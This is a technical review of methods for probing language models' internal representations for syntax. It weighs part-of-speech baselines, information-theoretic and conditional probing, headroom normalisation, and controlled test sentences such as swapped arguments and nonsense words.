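The floor depends on the tag set. Universal Dependencies' 17 tags group "my" with "she", while the Penn Treebank's 45 tags include a separate one for possessive pronouns, which makes possessors easier to predict and raises the floor. A study can report the floor for both tag sets, as long as it treats sub-labels such as *aux:pass* the same way for the classifier and the probe.

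AUC requires one more step, because it ranks pairs of links, while the classifier labels them one at a time. The researcher can score two links by the probability that they have the same label, given only their tags:

$$P(\text{same label}) = \sum_t P(t \mid a, b)\, P(t \mid a', b')$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the head and dependent tags of one link, and $a'$ and $b'$ are those of the other. Ranking by this probability gives the highest pooled AUC possible using only the tags.

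The 400-edge example had 200 det, 100 nsubj and 100 obj edges. Two determiner–noun edges always share a label, so they score 1. Two verb–noun edges share a label about half the time, so they score 0.5. A mixed pair never shares a label, so it scores 0. These scores give an AUC of 0.97.

### Why the no-probe score is a poor floor

In the same example, vectors that contained only part-of-speech categories had a no-probe AUC of 0.90. They fell short of the tags-only classifier's 0.97 because cosine similarity is 1 for any two edges with the same pair of tags, even though two determiner–noun edges always share a label and two verb–noun edges share one only half the time. If a study used 0.90 as the floor, the tags-only classifier would appear to cover two-thirds of the remaining distance to a perfect score, although it uses only the tags.

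The no-probe score can also be too high to serve as a floor, because raw activations may contain information about how the sentence links its words. When the vectors in the example also encoded word order, their AUC was 1.0, which a probe would be unable to improve. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured a no-probe AUC of 80%, which could therefore be above or below the tags-only floor for their test set. They didn't report that floor.

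### Information-theoretic probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed measuring information instead of accuracy. If $T$ is the label and $R$ stands for the vectors, their mutual information is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The mutual information between the vectors $R$ and the label $T$ is the number of bits by which the vectors reduce uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty that remains, $H(T \mid R)$, can't be observed directly, but it is at most a trained probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A better probe gives a lower and more accurate estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues argue against the common advice to keep probes simple. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the one that did best on validation data.

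To compare the vectors with a simpler input, they use a control function $c$, which discards some of the information in $R$. It might, for example, replace a contextual vector with the word's fixed embedding. The gain is the information that the full vectors add:

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no calculation on $R$ can add information about $T$. The true gain therefore can't be negative.

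The theorem is awkward for probing because it implies that, with perfect probes, the gain over fixed embeddings would be the same for BERT as for an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors. A language model calculates its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. They also don't contain less if different sentences always produce different vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. The gain would therefore measure how much context matters for labelling relations in English.

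Real probes are imperfect, so their results do depend on the representation. Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on Universal Dependencies treebanks in 11 languages. The probe predicted relation labels from the vectors of both linked words. The table shows the estimated uncertainty, in bits, that remained in English.

| Input to the probe | POS tag | Relation label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 4.48 |
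| A code that only identifies each word | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| fastText (fixed word embeddings) | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| BERT vectors | 0.23 | 0.45 |

In English, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits for POS tags and 0.55 bits for relation labels. In six of the 11 languages, the estimated gain for POS tags was zero or negative, as low as −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, so where the estimate was negative, the probe on BERT must have fallen further short of perfect than the one on fastText. The estimated gains for relation labels were positive in every language, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

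Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline. The 12% is the English gain divided by the full 4.48 bits of uncertainty, most of which the words themselves already account for. Fixed embeddings leave only 1.00 bit, and BERT removes 55% of it, so the English result looks much more impressive when the gain is divided by what the embeddings leave. In Turkish, BERT removes about 4% of what fastText leaves.

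A control function could also return just the two words' POS tags, and the gain would then measure what the vectors add beyond part of speech. fastText only approximates this control, because it leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty about an English word's tag. Some of the 0.55-bit gain may come from BERT's vectors encoding whether a word such as "bear" is a noun or a verb.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but think that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but only the plain text is useful to someone without the key. They therefore use *usable information*, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. It replaces the true conditional entropy with the lowest cross-entropy that any probe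 in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the property and $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct value of $Y$. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, so a language model can make syntax easier to extract than it is from the text. Hewitt and colleagues used linear classifiers as the family of probes.

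They also changed how probes are compared with a baseline. The usual method trains one probe on the vectors $\phi$ and another on the baseline $B$, then subtracts one score from the other:

$$\text{Perf}(\phi) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The square brackets mean that the two inputs are joined end to end, with zeros in place of the missing vectors.

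Suppose the vectors in the 400-edge example contain only one fact about each edge, whether the dependent comes before its head. It does in every det and nsubj edge but in none of the obj edges. The best guess from this fact is det for the first group and obj for the second, which is right for 300 of the 400 edges. The tags alone also give 300, because they identify all 200 det edges and guessing gets half of the other 200 right. Subtracting the two scores therefore gives a gain of zero, but a classifier with both inputs labels all 400 edges correctly, so the conditional gain is 25 percentage points.

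Hewitt and colleagues used layer-0 embeddings as their baseline and measured what the higher layers add. For ELMo, the gains in bits were:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS tag (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Relation label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

When we subtract the baseline's score, ELMo's second layer seems to gain a fifth less on POS tags than the first. The conditional gain hardly falls between the two layers, so most of what the second layer loses was already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers, the subtracted gain for POS tags also declines in the later layers, but information missing from the embeddings persists much deeper. For relation labels, conditioning reduces the differences between layers.

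These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the gain on relation labels could come from better tagging. The probe received only the dependent's vector, without the head's. ELMo's first layer added 1.00 bit about the label but only 0.22 bits about the dependent's own tag. If the layer helped only by clarifying that tag, the data-processing inequality would limit the gain on labels to 0.22 bits, so most of the gain probably comes from other information. This is only a rough argument, because the inequality doesn't strictly hold for usable information. The other information could also still be about part of speech, such as the tags of neighbouring words (for example, a verb right after "cat").

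A study of relation types could condition on tags directly. For a Polar Probe, the researcher would append a code for each word's tag to its vector and train a probe on the combination. A second probe would receive the same tag codes with zeros in place of the vectors. This gives a tags-only baseline that uses the same kind of map and the same cosine scoring. In the 400-edge example, this baseline can't exceed an AUC of 0.90, while the best ranking by tags reaches 0.97. An AUC between these figures isn't evidence that the probe finds anything beyond the tags, so a careful study would report both baselines.

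### Tags and BERT vectors as inputs to the same probe

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, trained a network to write out a sentence's constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank and varied the network's input to compare POS tags directly with BERT vectors.

| Input | Well-formed trees | Exact match, ignoring labels | Exact match with labels | Edit distance (lower is better) |
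|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.352 |
| POS tags | 16.2% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 0.295 |
| BERT and POS tags | 16.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.283 |

Part-of-speech tags alone did better than BERT alone on all four measures. Adding BERT to the tags improved only the edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct the output. Adding word2vec instead improved two of the four measures. Niu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information. They also report that performance is lower without word embeddings, but for BERT their comparison with tags alone supports this on only one measure.

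The results also don't show that BERT adds nothing to the tags. A network that receives both inputs could ignore BERT and do as well as with tags alone, so the lower scores must come from imperfect training, like the negative gains in the Turkish data. The tags also had an advantage because the output includes a POS tag for every word, which the network could copy from its input. Copying improves the edit distance and the labelled match, but it doesn't explain why tags did better when the scoring ignored labels. Since the tags-only network received the tags of the whole sentence in order, it is closer to a delexicalised parser than to a classifier that receives two tags.

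Niu and colleagues also trained a network on BERT, part-of-speech tags and Roark-Hollingshead distances, then replaced one of these inputs with random noise during testing. The distances assign each word a number based on the height of the tree, and the researchers proved that a sequence of them fully determines an unlabelled binary tree. Yet randomising the distances did the least damage. The share of well-formed trees fell from 18.1% to 14.8%, compared with 8.0% when they randomised BERT and 6.3% when they randomised the tags. The test therefore measures how much a trained network relies on an input, which can differ greatly from how much information the input contains.

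### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the full input. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U_H = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

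A probe's score is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. The floor is the largest share that the simple inputs can explain, and the ceiling is the largest share that the full input can explain. For categorical targets such as relation labels, accuracy replaces explained variance. $U_H$ is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 at the ceiling and negative below the floor.

Garg first tried the method on small transformers trained on simulated data, for which the reference points can be calculated exactly. The models had to combine several noisy studies of the same effect, which required inferring how much the true effect varied between studies. When Garg tested them on noisier studies, the probe's score for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the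 data had become less informative. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the models still captured about the same share of what was available. Either drop alone could be mistaken for worse representations, and comparisons of probing scores between languages or treebanks could run into the same problem.

The result depends on which inputs count as simple, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe's score. If no choice is obvious, a study can report a series of baselines, each with more inputs than the last. For relation types, the series could start with the part-of-speech tags of the two words, then add word order, the tags of neighbouring words and finally the words themselves.

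Underestimating the floor or the ceiling makes $U_H$ too high. If researchers can't estimate the ceiling, they can set it to 1, which can only make a positive $U_H$ too low.

### Four published claims against a text-only floor

Garg then applied the method to four influential claims about what language models represent. The floors came from classifiers and regressors that were given only simple features of the input, such as short sequences of letters in a place name. The ceiling for the board game Othello is 1 because the moves fully determine the board. Garg also set the other ceilings to 1, because they couldn't be estimated. The scores for places measure the share of variance explained, and the others are accuracies.

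| Target | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 70–77% |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 63–75% |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −17% to 4% |
| Othello board, black or white (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
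| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 14% |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2's activations encode the coordinates of named places. A name's spelling alone explains much of the variation in coordinates, but their probes explained much more for places across the world and across the US. They didn't for places in New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number that reveals the location.

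In Othello, whether a linear probe beat the floor depended on how researchers labelled the discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on sequences of moves and reported that it represents the state of the board. Othello moves flip the opponent's discs, so Garg calculated a floor from who placed each disc, without simulating any flips. With discs labelled black or white, a linear probe scored below this floor and a nonlinear one recovered 45% of the headroom. With discs labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, as Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023, a linear probe recovered 92%. The model does represent the effect of flips, but a linear probe can recover it only with the second set of labels.

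Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The evidence that this direction represents truth came mainly from transfer between datasets. On two datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicted whether a statement was true with 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score on them is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But a classifier trained on the wording of these comparisons was at chance on Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reached 97%.

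The claim about users had the least support. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. A classifier given only the text did about as well. Language models had role-played the users and written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of the user.

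$U_H$ is unreliable when the floor is high, as in these last results. With a floor of 0.97, one percentage point is a third of the headroom, so small errors change $U_H$ a lot. Garg compares the raw scores in such cases. The same applies to determiner–noun links in the English Web Treebank, where tags predict 98% of the labels and leave 2 points of headroom. Verb–noun links leave 58 points. Because the headroom varies this much, a separate score for each pair of tags is more informative than one overall score.

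### The method applied to the Polar Probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.95 for the Polar Probe and 0.80 without a probe. Chance is 0.50, so the raw activations already achieve

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.95 - 0.50} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of the probe's above-chance score. With the no-probe score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probe recovers

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.80}{1.00 - 0.80} = 0.75$$

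or 75% of the headroom. The first figure makes the probe's contribution look modest, and the second makes it look large, although both use the same scores.

Neither figure measures what the probe finds beyond part of speech, because 0.80 isn't the tags-only floor. If that floor were 0.70, the probe would recover 83% of the headroom. At 0.90 it would recover half, and at 0.95 none. The ceiling is uncertain too, since some sentences are ambiguous and annotators make mistakes. AUC measures ranking rather than explained variance or accuracy, so 0.20 of headroom in AUC isn't equivalent to 0.20 on Garg's scales. The calculation only illustrates the method until someone measures the floor on the same test links.

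### Replacing or subtracting the category means

The methods so far measure how well tags predict labels. Two other tests would directly check whether part of speech explains the no-probe score, by changing the activations and recalculating the AUC. Both start by averaging the vectors for each part of speech at the layer in question, using sentences that are not in the test.

In the replacement test, the researcher replaces each word's vector with the mean of its category. If the AUC stays near 0.80, the category means are sufficient to produce the score. There are two main problems:

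- A link between two words of the same category becomes a zero vector, which has no direction and no defined cosine. This affects all 10,861 links between two verbs in the English Web Treebank. The study has to exclude such links from both scores or declare how it treats them.
- Replacement removes all variation within a category, including noise that lowers the original score. In the 400-edge example with 4,096 dimensions, strong noise reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.83. Replacing the vectors would bring it back to 0.90. In real activations, this improvement could hide the loss of information about the sentence.

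A variant avoids both problems by replacing each word's vector with the vector of a random word of the same category from another sentence. This keeps the noise but breaks its connection with the sentence. However, the swap may also lower the AUC for reasons unrelated to syntax. Two words in the same sentence may share features, such as the sentence's topic, that cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other, and these features no longer cancel after the swap.

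In the subtraction test, the researcher subtracts the category mean from each vector and computes the AUC from the remainders. If the AUC falls to 0.5, the score depended on the differences between category means. If it stays above 0.5, something else also contributes, but that something may still be closely related to part of speech. Suppose four-fifths of the determiners are "the" and the rest are "a", each with its own fixed vector. After subtraction, the remainders for "the" and "a” point in opposite directions. Two det edges then have a positive similarity if they contain the same determiner, which happens 68% of the time, and a negative one otherwise. The AUC for det could therefore be as high as 0.68 only because the vectors identify the word.

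Subtracting the mean vector for each part of speech can also remove syntactic information. Almost all determiners are linked to their noun by det, so if a language model marked each one as "dependent in a det link", subtracting the determiner mean would remove that mark. The drop in AUC would then wrongly suggest that the vectors had encoded only part of speech. The problem is smaller for nouns, which occur in many relations, so the test is most informative for subjects and objects.

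No published study appears to have run either test on edge vectors. The closest work, *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (2021), describes averaging GPT-2's activations over many sentences with the same syntax to isolate what they have in common. These averages keep the whole structure of the sentence, so the subject and object positions have different averages even though both contain nouns. Comparing the AUC for these averages with the AUC for category means would show how much structure adds to part of speech.

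The test most similar to the subtraction test works on whole sentences. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averaged the activations of sentences with the same syntax or the same meaning, then removed the direction of this average from the activations of individual sentences. Removing the average for meaning left sentences with the same syntax about as similar as before, but removing the average for syntax made paraphrases less similar, and more so than removing a randomly chosen syntactic average. The researchers suggest that syntax also contains information that matters for meaning, such as where each noun stands relative to a verb. A category mean could likewise contain information beyond the category itself.

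*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Encoding Probe, which comes close to the replacement test. It reverses ordinary probing by using linguistic features to predict the activations. The researchers then remove a set of features and measure how much the unexplained variance in the activations increases. If the only feature is a word's POS tag, the best such prediction is the mean activation for its category, so the explained variance is the share of the variation between words that these means account for.

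Shen and colleagues found that syntactic features help reconstruct activations even when the probe also has fixed word embeddings. Their syntactic set combines POS tags with relation labels, tree depth and word position, so the result doesn't isolate part of speech. Removing only the relation labels would isolate it. But this test would still measure a share of the variance, and a small share can have a large effect on AUC, as the example with weak category clusters showed.

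## How can test sentences be built so that part of speech gives no answer?

Before running the test, a researcher can also remove the part-of-speech cue by choosing sentences in which the words' categories stay the same while the structure changes. A predictor given only the two words' tags can then do no better than chance. Three designs do this.

| Design | Example | What varies | Score it tests | Cues that remain |
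|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" | Which noun is the subject | Relation type | Word order |
| One tag sequence, two trees | "The coach saw the player with the telescope" | Whether "telescope" depends on "saw" or "player" | Relation existence | Word meaning, earlier sentences |
| Competing noun | "The mouse by the cat moves" | Which noun belongs to the verb | Relation existence | Order of the tags, adjacency, number agreement |

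None of these designs controls both scores. Swapping "chef" and "onion" changes only the labels, because both nouns stay linked to "chopped". The telescope sentence has the opposite limitation because, if the annotation supplies the link, the head's part of speech reveals whether the label is *obl* or *nmod*.

### Swapped subjects and objects

The meanings of "chef" and "onion" suggest that the chef did the chopping, which is right for "The chef chopped the onion" but wrong for "The onion chopped the chef." If a study includes both sentences, the information in a fixed word vector, including part of speech, meaning and animacy, gives no net advantage in identifying the subject.

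The cancellation is nearly exact for AUC. With fixed vectors, the edge between "chopped" and "chef" is the same in both versions, but it is a subject link in one and an object link in the other. The set of subject edges is therefore identical to the set of object edges. If a study has $N$ pairs of sentences and no two different edges are parallel, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4N}$$

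The score falls below chance because each edge has an identical copy with the other label. It is 0.25 for one pair of sentences and 0.4995 for 486 pairs, so a score clearly above 0.5 must come from information in the rest of the sentence.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, ran a test of this kind on BERT and GPT-2, with single nouns instead of edges. They trained a probe, a network with 64 hidden units, to decide whether a noun was a subject or an object. The training data contained 864 of each, from Universal Dependencies treebanks, so part of speech alone would give 50% accuracy. They trained a separate probe for each layer and one for the word embeddings without position codes.

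Before swapping anything, they sorted ordinary nouns by whether the embedding probe guessed their role correctly. Accuracy was high at every layer for nouns with the expected role, but became high only after the middle layers for the others. Accuracy for this second group starts low partly because of the sorting, since the embedding probe gets all of these nouns wrong by definition, but the sorting doesn't explain the later rise. Expected roles are much more common, so average accuracy is high at every layer and hides the difference.

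For the swapped test, Papadimitriou and colleagues searched the treebanks for verbs whose subject and object were nouns of the same number, excluding nouns that were part of a compound or a full name. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) reuses the set and reports that it contains 486 natural sentences, each with a swapped version. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, so the vector for "onion" differs depending on the noun's role.

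The automatic swaps sometimes produce flawed sentences. "A hand raises her girl" is odd but grammatical, while "When the inches become a few plants tall" makes no sense and doesn't contain a good example of an object. Errors like these probably make the test harder, so they don't undermine the positive result.

Word order is the harder problem. In the simple model of category means, adding a small shift for word order raises the AUC on swapped pairs from 0.5 to 1.0. Papadimitriou and colleagues addressed part of this by training and testing probes on scrambled sentences in which no word moved more than two places. Accuracy on nouns with unexpected roles fell close to chance, so a noun's rough position isn't enough to predict its role. But the scrambling can also put a subject after its verb, so this control doesn't rule out a probe that detects only whether the noun comes before or after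 the verb.

This matters especially for GPT-2, which gave similar results. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it calculates the vector for "chef" in "The chef chopped the onion" before it reaches the verb. The vector can reflect that no verb has appeared yet, but not that "chopped" takes "chef" as its subject.

Questions could separate the two cues. In "Which mouse did the cat chase?", both nouns come before "chase", so a rule based on whether a noun comes before or after the verb can't distinguish the object "mouse" from the subject "cat". As before, swapping the nouns cancels out what the words themselves contribute. A delexicalised parser could still find the answer from the full tag sequence, but it would need more than one noun's position relative to the verb.

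Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, got a less favourable result with whole sentences. They compared pairs of sentences in which the agent (the one acting) and the patient (the one acted on) were either the same or reversed. In four language models, overall similarity between sentences reflected syntactic similarity but not whether the roles were reversed. People's similarity judgements did reflect the roles. They also found little evidence of role information in any subset of hidden units, although some attention heads captured it robustly.

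The two studies are partly compatible. Overall similarity counts every dimension at its original scale, so a small difference between roles can have little effect on it, but a trained probe can learn to amplify that difference. Agent and subject are also different properties. In "The onion was chopped by the chef", the subject is the onion, which is the patient. Still, a no-probe score depends on the same kind of untrained similarity that failed to distinguish the roles, so a poor score on swapped sentences would not show that the activations lack the information.

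### One tag sequence with two trees

Word order and the full sequence of tags are enough to solve a swapped pair, but they don't determine who has the telescope in "The coach saw the player with the telescope", an example from *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007). The tags are the same whether the coach used the telescope or the player had it. The same work cites a 2006 study by Dalrymple in which 29.5% of 2,105 sentences had competing parses with identical tag sequences.

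An ambiguous sentence can serve as a test only if something selects one of its two readings. One string of words produces one set of activations, and a probe will recover one tree from them, which can't be correct for both readings.

The easiest way is to change the last word, as with "relish" and "spots" in the sentences about the cat and the mouse. But the word's meaning then gives the answer, and a probe on layer-0 embeddings might find that answer too.

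An earlier sentence can determine which reading of an ambiguous test sentence is correct without changing its words. For example, a researcher could put "The coach had a telescope" before one copy of the test sentence and "One player had a telescope" before the other. A probe on fixed word vectors would give the same answer for both copies and be right exactly half the time. To do better, a probe on contextual vectors would have to use information from the earlier sentence.

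Even this would not guarantee that it had found a parse of the second sentence. Mentioning "player" next to "telescope" could make the two words' vectors more similar regardless of grammar. A low score would also be hard to interpret, since the language model might have failed to resolve the ambiguity.

For left-to-right models, the words that determine the correct parse must come before the words being tested. In "The teacher believed the boy", "boy" is the object of "believed". In "The teacher believed the boy was lying", "boy" is the subject of a new clause. The model computes the vectors for "believed" and "boy" before it reaches "was", so they are the same in both sentences, and a probe that uses only those two vectors can't be right for both.

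*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a probe that gives probabilities for a link in either direction between two words and for no link, rather than a single tree. The researchers trained the probe on the Penn Treebank and applied it to two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence openings. One kind resembles "The teacher believed the boy", and the other resembles "While the man hunted the deer", where "deer" may turn out to be the subject of the next clause.

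The probe always gave some probability to both valid readings. For openings like the one about the teacher, it gave more probability to the reading with no link between verb and noun. For openings like the one about the deer, it gave more to the reading with "deer" as the object, which later turns out to be wrong. The preference was consistent in all layers except the last, where the probe performed poorly.

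The two constructions pair a verb with a noun in the same order, so those two tags can't explain the different preferences, but the particular verbs or the word "While" could. To rule these out, a study would need to keep the verb and opening words the same and vary the earlier context.

### A competing noun next to the verb

In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject of "moves" is "mouse", but "cat" is next to the verb. Both are nouns, so their part-of-speech tags don't show which one is the subject. A method that links each word to its neighbour did reasonably well on ordinary text but would score zero on the subject links in sentences like this.

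In their 2025 follow-up, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences to test the Structural and Polar Probes under such conditions. Each sentence had one to three levels of nesting, in one of three structures:

- prepositional phrases, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves";
- centre embedding, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves";
- right branching, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves".

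The researchers drew the words from small shared lists of nouns, verbs, prepositions and determiners. The probes had been trained on natural text, where their accuracy already fell as distance and depth increased. On the constructed sentences, the researchers scored only the link between a subject and its verb.

A single prepositional phrase was enough to make the Polar Probe produce more incorrect parses than correct ones. The probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. Because a tree has a fixed number of links, the extra link displaced a correct one, here the preposition's *case* link. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which uses context on both sides.

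The mistakes could come from the competing noun or from the distance between subject and verb. To separate the two, the researchers also used adverbs as fillers. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the subject and verb are as far apart as in "The mouse by the cat moves", but there is no second noun. Distance alone had already lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 at three words. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly with distance than the Structural Probe's.

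The second noun's grammatical number also affects the probe's accuracy. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb agrees only with "keys". If both nouns are singular or both are plural, the verb's form fits either. The Polar Probe did worse when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, and the difference was highly significant at every level of nesting. Distance can't explain this, because the sentences have the same length and structure. Giving the verb an ungrammatical form also increased errors.

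Whether number counts as part of speech depends on the tag set. Universal Dependencies gives "keys" and "cabinet" the same tag, but the Penn Treebank's finer tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and the verb forms that agree with them. Those tags therefore help identify the subject of "are". When both nouns have the same number, this distinction no longer helps, and the probe also does worse on those sentences.

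The other two structures vary depth and distance separately. In right-branching sentences, each subject is the same distance from its verb, and accuracy was highest for the first and last clauses. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject is deepest in the tree but closest to its verb, and accuracy improved with depth.

These results suggest that a probe with good average accuracy depends heavily on proximity when the categories don't settle the answer, but they don't show that the language models fail to represent the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention three other possible causes: training data dominated by neighbouring words, a representation that a linear map can't recover, and errors by the models. They suggest training probes on constructed sentences, which would help separate the first cause from the other two.

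### Nonsense sentences keep the part-of-speech cue

Another way to control for words is to replace them with meaningless ones. Maudslay and Cotterell do this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* and name their method after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". "The cat chases the mouse" might become "The blick snarms the frope". A reader can still tell that "blick" is probably the subject and "frope" the object.

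They inflected 1,361 pseudowords to make 2,377 forms and inserted these into the test sentences of the English Web Treebank. They then tested the Structural Probe and a perceptron probe, both trained on normal sentences, on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the Structural Probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The perceptron probe learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the annotation, so they scored it by UUAS.

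For comparison, they used several baselines with no information about how the words combine:

- a chain that links each word to the next;
- a "majority" tree made from the most frequent links between positions in training sentences of the same length;
- probes on layer-0 embeddings;
- probes on fastText word vectors with BERT's position codes attached.

The first two don't use the words, so their scores are the same on normal and nonsense sentences. The language models' scores all fell on the nonsense sentences, by an average of 15.4 UUAS points with the perceptron probe. BERT still led the fastText baseline by 20.4 points.

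The results were less favourable with the Structural Probe. BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the word chain's 0.584.

Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes themselves may generalise poorly to unfamiliar words. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but the researchers didn't have enough pseudowords to do this.

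This experiment doesn't test the POS confound, because each pseudoword had the same fine-grained part of speech as the word it replaced. Singular nouns stayed singular, verbs kept their form, and words such as "the" stayed in place. A delexicalised parser would receive the same tags for both versions and make the same predictions. The 15.4-point loss is therefore evidence about word meaning, or about the models' difficulty with unfamiliar words, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining score comes from tags.

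Some of BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead could still come from better information about part of speech. BERT can infer that "blick" is a noun from the determiner before it, while the fastText vectors rely only on the word's letters. A comparison with a probe on the correct tags would show how much of the lead comes from this difference.

The researchers also point out that undirected, unlabelled trees are easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, compared with just over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels. The larger number makes frequent tree shapes less useful as a shortcut, but it doesn't remove the POS confound, since tags help predict the labels.

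In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced one-third or two-thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with real words, rather than pseudowords, from the same syntactic context. One result was "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". They then tested whether linear probes could reconstruct the sentence's constituency tree from the vectors of neighbouring words.

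The scores below are F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe finds. Each probe was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on.

| Words replaced | RoBERTa | BERT | BERT with random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| One-third | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two-thirds | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's lead over the random baseline, 82.6 to 51.4, comes from ordinary text, so it can't by itself separate syntax from meaning. When two-thirds of the words are replaced, the lead falls by only 3 points, to 28. Comparing BERT with its own randomised version is fairer because the architecture is the same. BERT's lead falls from 29 points to 25 when the words are replaced.

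As in the Jabberwocky experiment, the replacements preserved part of speech. Each new word also had to have the same relations to its head and dependents as the word it replaced. A predictor that used only tags would do equally well on all three versions. Arps and colleagues were controlling for meaning, and the small loss suggests that the probes depended on it only in part. But some of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the loss came from missing meaning or broken syntax.

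Their random baseline gives some protection against the POS confound, because it kept BERT's trained input embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The probes on the random network therefore had access to most words' usual categories. The 25-point lead must come from something else, which could include the categories of nearby words. The labels are also closely related to part of speech, since a determiner followed by a noun is usually inside a noun phrase.

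*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) made nonce sentences more grammatical in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. It replaced only content words and added rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple". Annotators rated 78% of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method, but they judged only 39 sentences from each.

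Probes for labelled dependency trees kept most of their accuracy on the new sentences. Arps and colleagues take this to suggest that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. But the method again keeps the part of speech and the dependency relation of every replaced word. Scores also fell less for labels than for links, as we would expect if the labels depended largely on part-of-speech tags, which hadn't changed, although other explanations are possible.

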